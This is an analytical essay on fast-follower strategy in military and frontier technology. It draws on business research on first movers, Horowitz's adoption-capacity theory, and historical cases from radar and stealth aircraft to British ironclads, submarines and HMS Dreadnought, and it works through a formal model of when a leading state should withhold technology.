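# Fast-follower strategy in AI and other frontier technologies, and the intelligence it depends on

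## What is a fast-follower strategy?

A fast-follower strategy is a plan to let someone else be first with a new technology and to match or counter it soon afterwards. The phrase comes from business, where it describes a firm that waits for a competitor to open a market and then enters with its own product. Governments and defence analysts now also apply it to countries, for technologies ranging from fighter aircraft and satellites to artificial intelligence (AI). The first mover is the country that first develops or fields the technology, and the fast follower is the one that chooses to let it go first. The lag is the time between the leader reaching a level of capability and the follower reaching the same level. A contributor to a 2022 publication from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, who wanted the Pentagon to adopt the strategy, described its aim as keeping the lag as short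 as possible.

Military planners use "first" for several different acts. *First Mover Typology for the Space Domain* (McClintock, Langeland and Spirtas, 2023), a report from the research organisation RAND, separates four. A country can be first to innovate and invest, which takes years or decades. It can also be first to reveal a capability it had kept secret, first to manoeuvre its forces into position, or first to employ a weapon, which may produce a result within hours. A fast follower gives up being first to innovate and invest, but it may still intend to shoot first in a war.

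The same report has a useful rule for judging whether going first brings an advantage, which is that a country must do better than it could expect to do by waiting. It can be well ahead of its rival and still have gained nothing by hurrying. The second mover also knows what the first mover chose, and in some contests that knowledge is worth more than the head start.

### What it is easily confused with

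A country is a fast follower only if it decided to wait and prepared to catch up. A country that is behind may simply have neglected the field, and the result alone won't show which happened. According to a 2016 article published by the U.S. Naval Institute, the United States passed up early chances to lead in radar after the First World War, yet was at the forefront by 1942, largely because American industry had the necessary skills. That was a good outcome, but it looks more like the result of luck and a strong industrial base than of a plan.

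Even at the time, deliberate following can be hard to tell apart from inattention. David Pearson's *The Fast Follower* (2015), written for the Pentagon's acquisition university, uses the example of military vehicles. Tesla was betting on batteries and Toyota on hydrogen, and both were giving their patents away. In December 2014 the Pentagon asked for bids on a new class of 50,000 diesel vehicles. Pearson left readers to decide what the Pentagon should have done. The purchase was equally consistent with a patient follower that judged electric power unready and a buyer that had not been paying attention.

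Fast following is different from holding back a technology one already has, because a fast follower does not yet have the technology and is waiting for someone else to show that it works. In the Second World War, German researchers tested metallic chaff, which aircraft release to confuse enemy radar. Germany then stopped the programme for fear that the British would learn of it and develop a countermeasure. The British used chaff against Germany anyway. *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of US Army research by the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, cites the episode as a warning against such caution. Holding back and fast following can look identical to a foreign observer, because there is no weapon to see in either case.

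The third confusion is the most common in Washington, where "fast follower" often describes a government that follows its own country's companies. In July 2021 Neal Higgins, then a senior CIA official for digital innovation, said that the federal government had led the way in several technologies but needed to be a fast follower of industry in AI. The Washington Times (2021) reported that Higgins wanted the agency to find the best products on the market and bring them in as quickly as possible. He also said that the United States was ahead of every other country in AI, so he did not mean that the country was following a foreign rival.

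Most official American uses of the phrase are of this kind, and concern the lag between an American company's release of a technology and the American military's use of it. NCMA's *Becoming a Fast Follower*, from an association of contract managers, traces the Pentagon's duty to follow commercial technology to the 2022 National Defense Strategy. In January 2026 the Secretary of War set a deadline. The AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the US defence department now calls itself, requires the newest commercial models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. The same memorandum calls military AI a race in which "speed wins", and its author plainly does not want to let China go first.

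From here on, "fast follower" means a country that follows another country, but the two senses overlap in one respect. Pearson warns that technology developed by others is also available to many potential adversaries. A ministry that buys on the open market therefore competes with every other buyer on how fast it can put the purchase to use.

### From discovery to wide use

New technologies pass through several steps, and a different party can be first at each. Discovery is finding a principle, and invention is turning it into a working device. Fielding is putting the technology into military or civil use, as distinct from being able to build it. Diffusion is its spread from the first users to others, within or between countries.

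The gaps between these steps can be long. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026), a paper for Stanford's Hoover Institution, gives the example of penicillin, which scientists discovered in 1928 but doctors didn't use widely until the 1940s. Most American households got electric light almost 70 years after Edison's bulb.

Stealth aircraft show that a country can follow a rival in theory and still be the first to build the technology. *Method of Edge Waves in the Physical Theory of Diffraction*, by the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev (1962), showed how to calculate the way waves scatter from an object's edges. The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division had it translated into English. In the 1970s the Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for advanced research, began a secret programme to build aircraft that Soviet radar could not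 detect. According to the National Academies, the programme drew on Ufimtsev's research and produced the F-117, the world's first stealth aircraft, which played a decisive part in the 1991 Gulf War. The Americans had not set out to follow, so this is not a case of the strategy, but they did the two things it requires. They read a rival's published research, and they had an industry able to act on it.

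McClintock and colleagues count a first move from the point where a country invests in an idea. They cite Nikolai Ogarkov, a Soviet marshal who in the 1970s and 1980s theorised about rebuilding armed forces around advanced technology. The United States invested in a version of the idea and was first to field the resulting capabilities, so they would not call the Soviet Union the first mover.

The last step, spreading the technology, may matter most. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in the 2025 Good Authority podcast episode *Who will win the AI race?* that leadership in technology depends less on breakthrough inventions than on a country's ability to spread new technologies. If Ding is right, a country can lead without inventing first, provided it adopts new technologies quickly, but it would gain very little from copying inventions without spreading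 them.

### What the follower hopes to gain

The main attraction of following is its lower cost, because the pioneer has already paid for the research, special facilities and failures, and the follower pays only for the approach that worked. Pearson compares this to stock-car racing, where a driver tucks in behind the leading car to reduce air resistance and save fuel for a late pass.

The follower also gets proof that the technology works. Before anyone has built it, a government must weigh the chance that it is impossible or useless. Once a rival has it working, that doubt is gone, leaving an engineering problem with a known solution. The follower can also study the pioneer's mistakes without having to make them. These reasons have been close to compelling for small states with limited defence budgets and little room for failure. Kelvin Goh's *Beyond Fast Followership* (2026), a commentary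 from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, describes the usual practice of letting larger powers carry the expense and uncertainty, then buying once the technology, the doctrine for using it and the supply chains have settled.

Sometimes the follower does not need to match the leader's new capability, because countering it is cheaper. McClintock and colleagues note that analysts predicted as early as 1995 that adversaries could reduce America's advantage in satellite navigation by jamming the signals, and jamming has since become routine in war.

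How large are these gains? Pearson offers a striking pair of numbers from commerce, where first movers fail 47 percent of the time and fast followers only 8 percent. I'd be

 in the second group, a defence minister might think on reading this, and that would be too quick. Pearson does not name the research behind the figures. They also describe firms, and a firm that follows can enter only those markets that a pioneer has already shown to exist, so the failures that come from backing a bad idea all fall on the pioneer's side of the count. A state facing a rival's new weapon has less freedom to pick.

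### Early notice and a quick response

The strategy works only if the follower notices the leader's progress early and can respond quickly. Suppose a country needs three years to build and field its own version of a rival's system. If it learns of the system a year before the rival fields it and starts at once, the lag is two years. If it learns only on the day the system is fielded, the lag is three years, plus any time the cabinet spends debating whether to respond.

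To notice new developments, Pearson wants the follower's engineers to go beyond reading the news by working with universities and start-ups, reviewing papers for technical journals and taking leading roles in professional societies, so that they keep up with the leading edge without having built it. Responding quickly also helps. A country that can go from decision to fielding in one year can watch for longer than a country that needs five, so it knows more when it commits its money.

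Goh thinks both conditions are getting harder to meet in some fields. In the war in Ukraine, soldiers, engineers and manufacturers have modified small drones within days or weeks of each enemy countermeasure. No version stays current long enough to mature, so a country that waits for a mature one will wait forever. Goh also argues that a military which only buys finished systems gradually loses the technical judgement to evaluate them. If so, following can weaken a country's ability to notice important advances. Goh thinks the old approach still works for submarines and advanced fighters, which change more slowly.

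When a fast follower fails to notice what a rival is doing, the result is technological surprise, in which a technical advance, or its use or timing, catches decision makers off guard and unprepared. The National Academies describe surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, and they borrow four types of surprise from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. A rival may make a real scientific breakthrough, which is rare. It may also reveal something it developed in secret, progress faster than anyone expected, or use familiar equipment in a new way, as Germany did with its tanks in France in 1940. Langan Riekhof and Lin call a surprise "strategic" only if it overturns core planning assumptions and forces a major response.

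A fast follower expects a rival to succeed first. The danger is that the rival succeeds years earlier than estimated, or in a field that nobody was watching.

### Terms from AI

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which its developers set by training it on data. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given date, and it can fall well behind the frontier within a year. Because the frontier moves, a follower measures its lag as the time between the leader's model first reaching a given level of capability and its own model reaching the same level.

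Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run models, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Ideas about training spread through papers and people, but a country has to buy, rent or make its chips, so compute is the hardest part of a leader's position to copy.

Open-weight models and distillation also make following easier. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. A country that does so can use the model that same day, even if it is years away from being able to train its equal, so its lag in fielding AI may be very different from its lag in building it. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower puts many questions to the leader's model and trains its own model on the answers, so it needs access to those answers but not to the stronger model's weights.

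### Open questions

In May 2026, Langan Riekhof and Lin closed their paper with a list of questions that Hoover's Tech Futures Lab hopes to answer over time. Five of them concern leading and following. Langan Riekhof and Lin ask which potential breakthrough would give its first mover the greatest advantage and why, and what features of a technology indicate that going first is worthwhile. They also ask when it is better to be a fast follower, and what resources and cultural habits a country needs to sustain that strategy.

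## How long does a first mover's lead last?

Business scholars have studied first movers for longer than defence analysts have, and with many more cases. Their usual starting point is a review, *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988), which traced a pioneer's advantage to three sources. A pioneer can lead in technology, either because its costs fall as it gains experience or because it wins a patent race. It can acquire scarce assets, such as a raw material or a good location, before others want them. It can also win customers who would later have to spend money or effort to switch to a rival. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

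Followers have advantages too. They can copy more cheaply than the pioneer could invent, learn from its mistakes, and sometimes use a new technology to enter the market. The pioneer is often slow to react because it has money tied up in old factories or doesn't want to undercut a product that still sells. Digital Equipment Corporation pioneered the minicomputer but collapsed when personal computers arrived.

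*First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites studies from the early 1980s by the economist Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate a patented innovation for about 65 percent of the pioneer's costs. The saving is useful, but followers still bear most of the cost. Imitators had copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. In a study of 46 major product innovations, the average wait before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products launched between 1967 and 1986.

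### How often pioneers lose their markets

For a long time, research suggested that moving first was an advantage. Pioneers in the most widely used business database held about 29 percent of their markets, well ahead of later entrants. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the data overstated the pioneers' advantage. The database left out firms that had failed and relied on firms to describe themselves, and 52 percent called themselves pioneers. Golder and Tellis instead used magazines and books written while each market was young to work out who had really been first.

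Among the 36 product categories that could be analysed in full, 47 percent of pioneers had failed, and only 11 percent of pioneers still led their markets. The average pioneer held 10 percent of its market. For the 16 products launched after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years. The mean was 12 years, because a few pioneers led for much longer.

The 47 percent is the same figure that Pearson gave for first movers. His 8 percent for fast followers also appears here, but as the failure rate of what Golder and Tellis call early leaders, the firms with the largest market share while a market was first growing. Golder and Tellis selected these firms for their success, so a low failure rate is to be expected. The early leaders also entered 13 years after the pioneer on average, too late to be called fast followers.

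Golder and Tellis count 3M, which sold a copying machine in 1950, as the pioneer in copiers and Xerox, which entered in 1959, as a follower. Lieberman and Montgomery disagree because they think Xerox pioneered a separate product, the plain-paper copier. The failure rate of pioneers depends on how such cases are classified, and there is no neutral way to classify them. The same problem arises with weapons, where the length of a lead depends on what counts as catching up.

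A pioneer's lead in market share can outlast its lead in profit. *Sustainable Pioneering Advantage* (Boulding and Christen, 2003) found that firms that went first kept their larger share but became less profitable than their followers after 12 to 14 years, because their costs were higher. In UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs*, Lieberman concludes that "on balance, first-movers don't do well". He advises giant firms to be fast followers and small start-ups to pioneer, since start-ups have no better option.

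Only part of this carries over to states. Switching costs hardly matter between enemies in a war, although they may tie allies to a leader's equipment. Scarce assets matter a good deal, as uranium did in the 1940s and advanced chips do now. States rely on secrecy where firms rely on patents, and armed forces are at least as prone to inertia as companies. The biggest difference is that a state may need its lead for only one summer of a war, whereas a firm that leads for five years and then loses its market has probably wasted its money.

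### What a state needs in order to copy

The political scientist Michael Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory is the best-known account of why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly spread at all. In this theory, a state's capacity to adopt an innovation that others have shown to work depends on two variables. The first is financial intensity, the money and industry a state must mobilise to adopt the innovation, which is lower when civilian companies already make most of the parts. The second is organisational capital, a military's ability to change itself. An innovation demands a lot of organisational capital when it changes what a force regards as its main task or threatens the standing of the officers in charge, such as fighter pilots in an air force.

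According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's review of Horowitz's 2010 book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, nuclear weapons, one of the book's four cases, cost an enormous amount but don't require a military to reorganize. In the early decades they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. They have become cheaper as knowledge has spread, and a state can pay for them gradually. Many states that could afford the bomb have chosen an alliance with the United States instead.

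Aircraft carriers are hard on both counts. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918, but its admirals had made their careers in battleships and saw carrier aircraft mainly as spotters for the guns. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) recounts that the American and Japanese navies were less committed to the battleship and worked out that a carrier was a mobile airfield. They overtook Britain without having to steal its secrets, and were then very difficult to catch because launching and recovering aircraft at sea while coordinating with other ships is hard to learn. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed. Most navies have preferred submarines and anti-ship missiles, which threaten carriers at a fraction of the cost.

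Being ahead can become a burden, as it did for Britain's navy. HMS Dreadnought introduced a new type of battleship that made older ships obsolete. Rising naval powers such as Germany had fewer old ships to replace, and after an early period of inferiority they gained ground on Britain.

The fourth case, suicide bombing, extends the theory beyond rich states. The method is cheap, so money can't explain who used it. But it is demanding for an organisation, which must find people willing to kill themselves and loses trained members with every attack. Horowitz argued that older groups with a record of success, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, were too set in their ways to adopt it, while al-Qaeda was not. In his statistical analysis of 233 terrorist groups, younger groups were more likely to adopt it.

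Two other political scientists, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli, disputed that analysis in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (2015). They objected first to how he measured age. Horowitz subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that existed only in 1983 counts as 23 years old and one that existed only in 2005 counts as one year old. The measure therefore records how recently a group began. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and some of them may have formed intending to use it. The Gillis also thought that size was a better sign of rigidity than age, and that Horowitz should have allowed for differences in motive. They added a measure of how heavily mechanised each group's enemy was, reasoning that a well-armoured opponent gives a group more cause to use suicide attacks. Horowitz's main variable then lost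 statistical significance in seven of their nine models.

According to the Gillis, Horowitz answered that founding date is the right measure because what matters is whether a group formed before or after suicide bombing appeared in 1981. He saw no reason in his theory for size to matter. He also pointed out that bombers mostly attack fixed targets such as police stations, so an enemy's stock of armoured vehicles is a poor guide to motive. He ran new tests that excluded groups that had disappeared before 1987. The Gillis replied that these tests still could not distinguish a flexible organisation from one that had simply emerged after 2001.

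The Gillis seem to be right about age, and Horowitz has a fair point about the vehicles. The dispute matters less for states than it might appear to, because the Gillis accept that organisational obstacles slow the spread of military innovations in general, and found such obstacles themselves in drone warfare. But the dispute does remove the largest dataset behind the theory, which for states rests on a few well-studied histories.

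### Radar, the atomic bomb and stealth

Horowitz explains who can follow, but he doesn't estimate how many years a lead lasts. Lieutenant Colonel Mark Brow, a US Air Force intelligence officer, tried to do so in *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (2017). He compared three twentieth-century leads on four variables: the political context, the leader's scientific and industrial resources, its success in keeping secrets, and how well it fitted the technology into its forces and strategy, which he calls systemic integration.

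| Technology | Leader | Brow's dates for the lead | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-warning radar | Britain over Germany | About nine months in 1940 | Germany built an effective warning system once Allied bombing began |
| Atomic bomb | United States over the Soviet Union | 1945 to 1949 | The first Soviet test |
| Stealth aircraft | United States over everyone | Mid-1980s to 2002 | Chinese and Russian air defences in depth |

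Britain's nine-month lead over Germany in radar was long enough to win the Battle of Britain, even though German sets were smaller, more accurate and easier to move than the British Chain Home stations. Germany also had nearly twice Britain's share of the world's military and industrial resources in 1940. But Britain had one clear purpose, to stop bombers. Air Chief Marshal Hugh Dowding's Fighter Command linked the radar stations to a control system that directed fighters to incoming raids, so pilots didn't have to patrol around the clock. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about as much as one battleship.

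The American atomic monopoly lasted much longer than that, but not nearly the 20 years or more that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, expected. Stalin had ordered his scientists to build a bomb quickly and ignore the cost, and his spies were inside the American laboratory at Los Alamos. The physicist Klaus Fuchs had told the Soviets about plutonium by early 1943, more than two years before the Nagasaki bomb revealed it to everyone else. Brow thinks the Soviet Union would have succeeded without spies, only somewhat later. The Los Alamos scientists had similarly warned in September 1945 that the bomb involved no new principles and that other countries could probably build one within a few years.

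Brow gives a lag of nine months for the hydrogen bomb, from the American test in November 1952 to a Soviet one in August 1953. That is too short, because the 1953 Soviet device was of a different and much weaker design. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage bomb like the American one until November 1955. As with Xerox, the lag depends on which event counts, and here it is either nine months or three years.

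Estimates of how long the American lead in stealth lasted vary even more, depending on what counts as its end. In the 1991 Gulf War, F-117s made up 2.5 percent of the force but attacked 31 percent of the first day's targets. Brow ends the lead in 2002, when a Washington research group published its first papers on anti-access strategies, but that date reflects think tank research more than changes in air defence. The lead could also be said to end in 1999, when Serbian forces shot down an F-117, though Brow blames that loss partly on poor mission planning. If it ended only when a rival had a stealth fighter in service, which China first did in 2017, it lasted more than 30 years.

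The US lead in stealth lasted as long as it did partly because of luck. The United States designed stealth aircraft to get past Soviet air defences, but the Soviet Union collapsed without ever facing them in combat. The aircraft flew instead against Iraq and Serbia, neither of which could have built an equivalent. Brow sensibly concludes that a lead over a weak state is little evidence of how long one would last against a strong one.

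His ranking of the four variables is less convincing. He puts integration and an unstable political setting at the top and says that secrecy can extend a lead only slightly. Three cases are too few to rank four variables, and one of them, the atomic bomb, is evidence against his ranking. By his own account, integration mattered little for the bomb, while espionage shortened the American lead considerably.

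### Have weapons become harder to copy?

The Gillis returned to the subject in a 2019 article in *International Security* on why China had not caught up with American weapons. They argued that the growing complexity of weapons outweighs the advantages many scholars had assumed latecomers enjoy, including those from globalisation and computer espionage. Before the First World War, Germany could match British battleships because its shipyards and steelworks already had most of the skills required. A modern stealth fighter depends on a great many parts that must work together, and much of the knowledge of how to make them do so is in the heads of experienced teams, so a spy can't get it by stealing the drawings.

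Chinese weapons since then give the argument mixed support. The J-20, China's first stealth fighter, entered service about 12 years after the American F-22, despite a long campaign of industrial espionage. The Chinese navy had been working on carrier operations for two decades when Horowitz wrote in 2018 that it was "only just starting to build real competency". Both delays fit the Gillis' argument. But in November 2025 China commissioned a carrier with electromagnetic catapults, eight years after the United States commissioned the first ship to have them. Its shipbuilders had skipped the steam catapults that American carriers used for half a century. The Gillis' claim is about performance, and no outsider can say how well these ships and aircraft would fight, so the dates alone can't settle it.

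The argument is also an incomplete guide to how long a lead will last, because complexity protects a leader from imitation but not from a counter, which may be far simpler than the weapon it defeats. China reduced the value of American stealth fighters by building layers of radars and missiles to keep them at a distance, and on Brow's account that worked well before its own stealth fighter, the J-20, flew.

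### Technologies that are not weapons

Railways, unlike stealth, had a civilian market. Merchants who wanted to move goods built dense networks across Europe, so no army could keep a lead in railways for long. Horowitz notes that every European country had railways, rifles and the telegraph at around the same time in the mid-nineteenth century. Prussia got ahead by being the first to combine them, and other armies then reorganised to do the same.

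In a 2018 article, Horowitz describes two possible futures for military AI, which he regards as closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a weapon. In the first, armed forces use much the same AI as businesses do. Companies spread it around the world for profit, leads are brief, and the advantage goes to whichever military reorganises best around tools that everyone has. In the second, the important military uses have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a battle at machine speed might be one such use, since it would depend on classified information and have to withstand an enemy's attempts to deceive it. Rivals would find it hard to copy, so a lead could last.

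He also saw that the cost of computing could either lengthen or shorten a first mover's lead. Developers need far more hardware to train an advanced system than to run it. If training stays expensive, only rich countries and companies can build the best systems, but a finished system is software that can be copied and used elsewhere.

Much of what has happened since fits the first future. The Department of War's 30-day deadline for commercial models would make little sense if the useful systems were purely military, and American and Chinese developers measure the gap between them in months. The second future could still hold for battle management, the area outsiders can see least.

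Jeffrey Ding, who stresses the spread of technology over its invention, applies this view to military power with Allan Dafoe, a scholar of AI governance. They argue that general-purpose technologies, such as steam power, electricity and the computer, which find uses across a whole economy, change armed forces broadly but late, and that much of the effect comes indirectly, through more productive industry. They call this a general-purpose military transformation. In their account, the militaries that gain most are those that can draw on a strong civilian industry in the technology, whether or not their country invented it. Their main case is electricity, which reached armed forces through factory motors, radio, lighting and much else. No single electrical weapon gave its first owner a decisive lead.

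If that holds for AI, building a model a few months earlier matters much less than having many engineers and firms that know how to use one. But AI may advance or spread faster than electricity, which took decades to spread and so gave latecomers plenty of time. A follower would have much less time to catch up on a technology that helped its owners improve it further, or that spread through an army in a year.

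### What lengthens or shortens a lead

Nobody has enough cases to weigh the conditions against one another, but several recur in both the commercial and the military evidence.

- A lead lasts longer if followers need costly, specialised hardware or a scarce input that the leader controls. It is shorter if the essential knowledge fits in a paper or a file.
- A large civilian market shortens a lead, because companies will spread the technology for profit.
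- Difficult reorganisation protects a leader that has already managed it, as with American carriers. It can also cost the inventor its lead, as with British ones.
- A determined rival with comparable industry will close the gap sooner than a weak one. Stalin's willingness to pay any price was something Groves left out of his estimate.
- A cheap counter shortens a lead however hard the original is to copy.
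- Secrecy helps most before a technology is first used. Afterwards every rival knows that it works.

Rapid technical change can help either the leader or its followers. Firms that pioneered second-generation mobile telephony in Europe lost their advantage in both market share and profit when the third generation arrived. Samsung, by contrast, led through successive generations of memory chips because it put the high early profits from each generation into developing the next. Rivals may overtake a leader in any generation if it has to start afresh each time, but a leader that can fund each generation with profits from the last may stay ahead even though rivals copy all its products.

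## Why would a leading country hold back and let a rival move first?

When a leading country puts a technology into service, it shows its rivals what works. If they can copy the technology sooner than they could have invented it, the leader may do better to field something short of its best and keep the rest in reserve. In *Slowing Down to Keep the Lead in Military Technology*, Blanken and Lepore (2011) modelled this choice formally. They found that a state with a large technological lead should sometimes withhold new technology and release it only to surpass what a rival has built.

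A leader that lets a rival move first and then responds isn't quite a fast follower, but the order of events is the same.

### The model, with numbers

Each state in the model has a capacity, meaning the most advanced technology it could field. It can field anything up to that level, match its rival, or drop out. Each period, its capacity grows either by a factor, alpha, through its own research or by copying what its rival last fielded, whichever takes it further. It can't copy technology its rival could have fielded but didn't, and the case for holding back depends entirely on this limit.

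Suppose alpha is 1.2, so that research adds 20 percent to capacity each period. The leader has a capacity of 10. The follower has 5, fields all of it, and will reach 6 next period through its own research. If the leader fields 10, the follower copies it and reaches 10. If the leader fields only 6, the follower learns only what it was about to discover itself, and reaches 6. The leader reaches 12 in both cases.

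| | Leader fields 10 now | Leader fields 6 now |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in fielded levels, this period | 5 | 1 |
| Gap in capacities, this period | 5 | 5 |
| Capacities next period | 12 against 10 | 12 against 6 |
| Gap next period, if both then field everything | 2 | 6 |

By holding back, the leader gives up 4 points of superiority now and gains 4 next period. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much the government cares about the future and how much it values a reserve. The discount factor measures how much it cares about the future. At a factor of 1, an advantage next period counts as much as one today, and at 0.5 it counts half as much. Let g be the value of a point of extra capacity relative to a point of extra strength in service.

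Now suppose the government's payoff in each period is the gap in fielded levels plus g times the gap in capacities, and the contest ends after two periods. Holding back lowers the payoff by 4 in the first period. In the second, it raises the payoff by 4 from fielded levels and 4g from capacities, and the government multiplies these gains by its discount factor. Holding back is therefore better when the discount factor is greater than 1/(1+g), which is two thirds if g is 0.5.

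A government that thinks war is likely this year should field everything it has, while one that expects a long peace can wait. But if g is zero, holding back is worthwhile in this two-period version only if the discount factor exceeds 1, so even a perfectly patient government gains nothing by it. The reserve must therefore have some value while it is held back. It might, because a leader with a better design ready can answer a rival's new weapon quickly, and the rival will have spent money on something obsolete. The reserve can't do much to deter the rival beforehand, however, if the rival doesn't know it exists.

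The leader has capacity worth hiding only if it has more than alpha times the follower's, where alpha is the factor by which the follower's capacity would grow without help. In the example that threshold is 6, and the leader, at 10, is well over it. Faster technical change raises the threshold. With an alpha of 1.5, the follower would reach 7.5 on its own, so only the leader's top 2.5 points are worth concealing. With an alpha of 2, the follower would reach 10 on its own, so the leader has no reason to hold back.

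The straight-line payoff is a simplification. Blanken and Lepore assume diminishing returns, so each further step ahead is worth less than the one before, which makes the answer less extreme. With a discount factor of 0.8 and g still at 0.5, the leader should field exactly 6 under straight-line payoffs. If each gap counts only as its square root, one simple way to represent diminishing returns, the leader should field a little under 8. It should then hold something back, but not all that it could.

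### Ironclads and "plunging"

Blanken and Lepore tested their model on naval rivalry in Europe between the end of the Crimean War in 1856 and the outbreak of the First World War in 1914. Britain began the period with by far the largest navy. Over those years, wooden sailing ships that fired solid shot a few hundred yards gave way to turbine-driven steel ships that fired explosive shells for miles. William Gladstone, the prime minister, complained that battleship design changed as quickly as the fashion in ladies' hats. A new design could make the existing British fleet worthless, so Britain had more to lose from innovation than any other country.

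In 1858 France began work on the Gloire, a wooden warship with iron armour that older ships could hardly damage. That year Sir Baldwin Walker, who was responsible for British warship design, advised the Admiralty that Britain had no interest in introducing a costly new type of ship until a foreign power forced it to, and he thought France now had. Britain responded with HMS Warrior, which was launched 13 months after the Gloire, had an iron hull, and was much bigger and faster.

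Admiral John "Jackie" Fisher, who headed the Royal Navy from 1904 to 1910, later gave this strategy a name. He advised that a navy should put off building a ship until the last possible moment, when its rivals' designs were too far advanced to change, and then "plunge" with a design 50 percent better. Fisher counted on Britain's fast shipyards and plentiful money to get the new ship to sea no later than the one it was meant to beat. Blanken and Lepore describe their model as a refinement of this "roughly articulated" idea.

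The ironclad episode fits, although secrecy had little to do with it. Britain's reserve capacity lay in ironworks and shipyards that any French visitor could see but France could not quickly reproduce. Ron Lehman drew a similar lesson from the American reaction to the Soviet Union's 1957 launch of Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. According to Davis and Nacht's (2018) summary of his chapter in their collection *Strategic Latency*, being able to respond effectively matters more than reacting to every advance that might become a threat.

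### Did Britain hold back the submarine?

Submarines look like a purer case of withholding. Britain depended on surface ships to blockade its enemies, so it was better off if nobody developed a cheap boat that could sink those ships. In a 1901 internal memorandum, Sir Arthur Wilson, the admiral in charge of building the navy's ships, wrote that Britain couldn't stop invention, but "we can avoid doing anything to encourage it". He explained that an inventor had brought in a good design in about 1879. Experiments showed that it was practicable, but the Admiralty gave him no further encouragement. It examined later designs and quietly dropped them too. Wilson believed that this had delayed the submarine by about 20 years, and he claimed that similar treatment had delayed the submarine mine by half a century.

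The document's author was judging his own work, and *BR 3043*, a Royal Navy reference book on the service's submarines, instead attributes the delay to the boats' poor quality. One of them, the Resurgam, was a 30-tonne steam vessel designed by the clergyman George Garrett. It appeared in 1879, so it may be the one Wilson remembered. The crew shut down the furnace before diving, then ran for about two miles on the heat left in the boiler. The boat vanished off the Welsh coast soon after its trials.

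Garrett then worked for the Swedish engineer Torsten Nordenfelt, who sold a boat to Greece and two to Turkey. Russia bought a fourth, which ran aground on the way there. All four failed when fully submerged because they could not keep level. An English yard at Barrow built the Turkish and Russian boats, which suggests that official discouragement had limited effect.

Britain's decision to hold back did not stop the French either. France ordered its first naval submarine in 1886, because some of its officers thought Britain's industry would always win a contest in surface ships. Its designers struggled for the next 14 years with the same problems as everyone else. The Narval, one of only two promising boats anywhere by 1900, needed at least 15 minutes to dive, and its crew suffered from exhaustion and nausea. *BR 3043* dates the first submarines with any real offensive potential to about 1900.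 If that is right, the Admiralty could not have delayed them by much.

The Admiralty changed its policy in 1900. In April the navy minister, Viscount Goschen, told Parliament that building submarines was no answer to submarines, since one could not fight another. In December the Admiralty ordered five from the British firm Vickers, but told Parliament that month only that a statement would come with the next year's budget. According to the bookseller Menrva Books, a collection of Admiralty documents shows that the navy had watched submarine development abroad since the American Civil War. It placed the first contract in secret while still doing nothing in public that might encourage its rivals.

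The five boats followed an American design by John Holland, and Vickers had the sole European rights to build them. According to *BR 3043*, the Admiralty ordered them though none of its officials had inspected one. In return it received the benefit of Holland's experiments and a promise of further American improvements. The first British boat began sea trials in April 1902, some months before the first of the equivalent American class. *BR 3043* concludes that "wait and see" may well have worked, and that Britain would probably not have progressed much faster by running its own experiments.

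All this supports waiting, but for reasons that have little to do with Blanken and Lepore's model. Britain had no working submarine to hold back. It was an unusually successful fast follower that let France and an American inventor go through 20 years of failures, then bought the version that worked.

The model fits the reversal of 1900 somewhat better, since it predicts that a leader will stop holding back once a rival comes close. Hugh Arnold-Forster, a junior minister at the Admiralty, wrote in 1901 that stifling the submarine had been the right policy but was no longer possible, and recommended "unostentatious progress". Blanken links the change to Germany's naval laws of 1898 and 1900, which began a large battleship programme. But the pressure in Parliament was a response to French submarines, and the German navy did not order a submarine until 1905.

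### The Dreadnought

Fisher's most famous ship, HMS Dreadnought, doesn't fit easily with the theory that reflects his own advice. Earlier battleships usually had four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones. The Dreadnought had ten heavy guns of the same size, and its steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Workers at Portsmouth laid its keel in October 1905, and it joined the fleet in December 1906.

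Sandhaus notes in *Britain and the German Naval Threat, 1908-1910* that HMS Dreadnought, by making older battleships obsolete, also wiped out Britain's advantage in numbers. Germany's first dreadnought entered service in October 1909, less than three years after the original. In the model's terms, Britain had fielded a 10 and Germany had copied it.

Britain may have been right to launch *Dreadnought* first. The political scientist Robert Farley has pointed out that Japan and the United States arrived at the all-big-gun idea before Britain. If so, Britain was not far enough ahead to have anything to withhold, and under the model its best move was to field the ship at once. Its old battleships would have lost their value within a few years whatever it did, and moving first at least gave it a head start in building the new ones. By 1914 all the major navies were measuring their strength in dreadnoughts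 and the related battlecruisers (Abbatiello 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*), and Britain still had the most.

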